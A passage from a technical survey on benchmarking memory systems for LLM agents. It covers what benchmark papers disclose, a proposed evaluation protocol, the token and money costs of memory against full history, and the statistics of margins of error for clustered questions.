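The instructions for answering also affected the scores. On LoCoMo, when DeepSeek Flash had to give a structured answer with sources, it scored 9.0 points lower with the full history than with search results. When it had to give a short phrase, it scored 1.1 points higher with the full history. The evidence was identical under both sets of instructions, so a protocol has to fix the instructions as well as the model.

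A list of conditions helps only if researchers report them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two published scores for the same model on the same coding benchmark that differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports, they still could not tell which to cite. They then scored twelve benchmark papers on five kinds of disclosure:

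- the exact version of the benchmark and its grader
- the software around the model, including its tools and stopping rule
- the model settings and the date of the run
- the cost
- a count of failures by type

Each item received a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models or gave a permanent identifier for the exact software environment.

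The gap between the two groups is less certain than the missing costs, because one person did the scoring in a single pass and the marks for cost look inconsistent. One older benchmark earned full marks for reporting training computation, while SWE-bench, an agent benchmark, also reported it but earned zero. None of the twelve is a memory benchmark, so the averages don't measure disclosure in memory research. *AgentAtlas* (2026) examined 15 agent benchmarks and found that only one strongly tested memory and state, and none strongly tested efficiency.

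Readers can tell whether two papers used different settings only if both papers disclose them. Disclosure alone doesn't make the results comparable, because the settings may still differ, so a shared protocol would also have to hold them constant.

### A protocol in one table

The protocol below combines these lists with the tests from earlier sections. Each row shows what stays the same for every system, what the researchers vary, and what they publish.

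| Part of the test | Fix | Vary | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Questions, evidence and order of ingestion | At least three lengths, one beyond the answering model's window | Accuracy at each length; tokens by a named tokenizer |
| Retrieval budget | Maximum tokens and memory calls per question | At least three budgets | Tokens and calls actually used |
| Models and judge | Exact versions, instructions and reasoning settings | A second answering model; a second judge on a sample | Agreement with people, including on vague wrong answers |
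| Baselines | Same questions and answering model | No memory, full history, plain retrieval, evidence only | All four scores beside the memory system's |
| Retrieval and use | Evidence labels for each question | Direct questions and tasks that need the same fact unprompted | Recall of all the evidence; accuracy when it is present; rate of unprompted use |
| Corruption | The record that each task depends on | Correct, corrupted or removed; several doses in the history | Loss at each dose; harmful actions; true information lost to screening |
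| Shift | A frozen system and a declared list of tuning data | One named change in facts, questions or tasks | Drop in accuracy and in the benefit of memory, beside an untuned control |
| Task stream | Tasks and feedback | Memory kept or wiped; several task orders | Gain by position; tasks that memory made worse |
| Cost | Hardware, prices and caching rules | Number of questions per history | Tokens, time and money for writing, maintenance and reading |
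| Sampling and failures | The list of questions, chosen in advance | Repeated runs | Result for every question; margins by conversation; all failed runs |

Some of these rows already have working examples. For retrieval budgets, *BudgetBench* (2026) uses five limits on the text that the model reads, from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens. Testing several limits matters because the best one depends on the task. In *Harness the Memory*, retrieving 20 records instead of one improved LoCoMo scores for every method tested. But on household tasks in a text simulation, retrieving five records instead of one lowered the best method's success rate by about seven points. *Harness the Memory* suggests that the extra records drew the model's attention away from its current surroundings, although attention was measured in a different model from the one that showed the drop.

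HEAMS shows the value of scoring retrieval and use separately. On LongMemEval, Mem0, HippoRAG 2 and MilaMem found evidence for at least 99% of the questions but answered only 71% to 73% correctly. The retrieval measure is probably too generous, though, so better search could help more than these scores suggest. On the million-token BEAM conversations, in-context memory got credit for finding evidence on 89% of questions, although it kept only about an eighth of the text. As with MemPalace's recall figure, finding any one of the necessary passages probably counts as a success, which is why the protocol measures recall of all the evidence.

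A shared protocol could test corruption in graded amounts by following *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026), which applies seven levels of memory load and four types of stress to the same base cases.

Testing a baseline without memory also exposes a different kind of false success. In HEAMS, an agent with no memory passed 94 of 100 checks on facts that the user had told it to delete, because it had never known them. HEAMS therefore counted a deletion only if the agent had answered correctly beforehand. Under that rule, the agent without memory scored zero, and the best memory system scored 47%.

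When some runs fail, a shared protocol needs to report accuracy on the runs that finished, accuracy on all runs, and the share that finished as separate numbers, as *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) does. For Mem0 in the MemDelta test, these would be 73%, 64% and 88%. *ECHO* (2026) also calls for researchers to freeze the list of test items in advance and publish failures alongside successes.

The judge needs a version number too. Spencer treats the judge and its instructions as part of the benchmark's definition, so changing either would create a new version of the benchmark. This rule is sensible for a shared protocol because scores can change a lot when only the judge's instructions change.

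### The cost of writing and reading

*Harness the Memory* surveyed 52 memory systems and found that only 21% had any measure of efficiency. Even a paper that measures efficiency may leave out part of the token use. HEAMS, for example, reports the tokens the agent uses for each question but not those the memory system uses to build its store.

The missing part can be most of the total. Let W be the cost of writing the memory for one history, n the number of questions about that history, and R the cost of reading and answering each one. Then:

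cost per question = W/n + R

Lin and colleagues' results show how much n, the number of questions per history, matters. On LoCoMo, where about 200 questions share each conversation, their ledger with search used 2,326 input tokens per question, including a share of the tokens used to write the ledger. That is 93% fewer than the 32,040 for full history. On LongMemEval-S, where each history has only one question, the same method used 115,743 tokens, slightly more than the 113,708 for full history.

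Memory becomes cheaper than full history, which costs F per question, when

n > W/(F − R)

For the LongMemEval-S figures, W is 113,740 and R is 2,003, so the threshold is 1.02. A second question about the same history would cut the input tokens per question to about half the number needed with full history. More elaborate systems need many more questions to break even. In experiments by He and colleagues, A-Mem used about 15 times as many tokens as the histories contained, so it would need more than 15 questions per history. These figures count input tokens only. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which can make repeated use of the full history cheaper than its token count suggests.

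Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit measured the same trade-off in money, comparing memory systems with resending the full transcript at every turn. In a 400-turn conversation with messages of about 200 tokens, on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning, Mastra Observational Memory was cheaper than resending the transcript from the start. Mem0 became cheaper at turn 82 and Hindsight at turn 356. Under some other settings, Hindsight was still up to 3.3 times more expensive at turn 400.

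They also tried to predict costs from conversation length and message size. The predictions were within about 7% for the full transcript and for a control that kept only the last ten turns, but were off by 18% to 69% for the memory systems. A memory system's cost depends on when it extracts, merges or rewrites records, so researchers have to measure it at each conversation length they care about.

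Time has the same problem as tokens. In HEAMS, Mem0 took 3 seconds per question on LoCoMo and 813 on LongMemEval, where it had to build a new store for every question. Neither figure measures how long a user would wait for a reply. One method in *Harness the Memory* builds a tree of summaries during the first question, so its average response time is high even though later responses are quick. *ECHO* therefore recommends timing the first search separately from later ones.

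### How many questions are enough?

A score from a limited set of questions has a margin of error. For n independent questions and accuracy p, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With LongMemEval's 500 questions, this is 4.4 points at 50% accuracy and 2.6 points at 90%.

By the same formula, LoCoMo's 1,540 questions would give a margin of 2.5 points. But they come from only ten conversations, so they are not independent. If a system stores one conversation badly, it may get dozens of related questions wrong. The usual correction divides the number of questions by the design effect:

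design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of questions per conversation, which is 154, and ρ is the correlation between results on two questions about the same conversation. If ρ is 0.02 and average accuracy is 50%, a system's underlying accuracy varies between conversations with a standard deviation of about seven points. The design effect is then 1 + 153 × 0.02 = 4.06, so the 1,540 questions give about as much information as 380 independent ones, and the margin doubles to 5.0 points.

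The correlation of 0.02 is an assumption. At 0.05, the questions would give only as much information as about 180 independent ones. If papers published scores for each conversation, researchers could estimate the correlation, though only roughly with ten conversations. Averaging ten runs, as Chhikara and colleagues did, reduces the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't solve the problem, because it adds no new conversations.

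Margins of error are wider for smaller samples. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used 665 questions from four LoCoMo conversations and reported margins of just under four points, but warned that these were too narrow. With the same assumed correlation, the margin at 50% accuracy would be about eight points.

When two systems answer the same questions, the margin on the difference depends on how often they disagree. If one system alone is right on b questions and the other alone is right on c, the margin is roughly

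1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

HEAMS reports that MilaMem answered 366 LongMemEval questions correctly and HippoRAG 2 answered 356, a lead of two percentage points. If only one system was correct on 100 of the questions, split 55 to 45, the margin of error would be 3.9 points and the lead could easily be due to chance. If only one was correct on just ten, all in MilaMem's favor, the margin of error would be 1.2 points and the lead would probably be real. The totals are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires each system's result on every question.

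Confirming a small lead takes many questions. If exactly one of two systems is correct on a fifth of the questions, a test needs about 3,900 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference. That is nearly twice as many as BEAM has.

Lin and colleagues accounted for the clustering by resampling whole conversations instead of single questions when they calculated their margins. They also checked each conversation separately and found that adding search results to the ledger improved the LoCoMo score in all ten, for both answering models. If the search results made no difference, the score would change in the same direction in all ten conversations only about twice in 1,024 tries. Ten conversations can therefore be enough to establish a large, consistent effect, even though they are too few to rank systems that score within a few points of each other.

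### Keeping the protocol affordable

Running every combination in the table would take far too long. Three history lengths, three retrieval budgets, two answering models and three doses of corruption already make 54 combinations per system. In HEAMS, HippoRAG 2 took 1,533 seconds per LongMemEval question, so a single run of 500 questions would take about 213 hours without parallel processing.

Changing one setting at a time from a common reference, as in MemDelta, reduces the 54 runs to eight. If the answering model plays no part in writing the memory, researchers need to rebuild the store only when the history changes, and can reuse it for every budget and answering model.

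This shortcut misses effects that appear only when two settings change together. History length and retrieval budget are the most likely to interact, because longer histories put more competing entries in the search results. Testing all nine combinations of the two would add four runs to the eight, and those four could reuse stores the researchers had already built.
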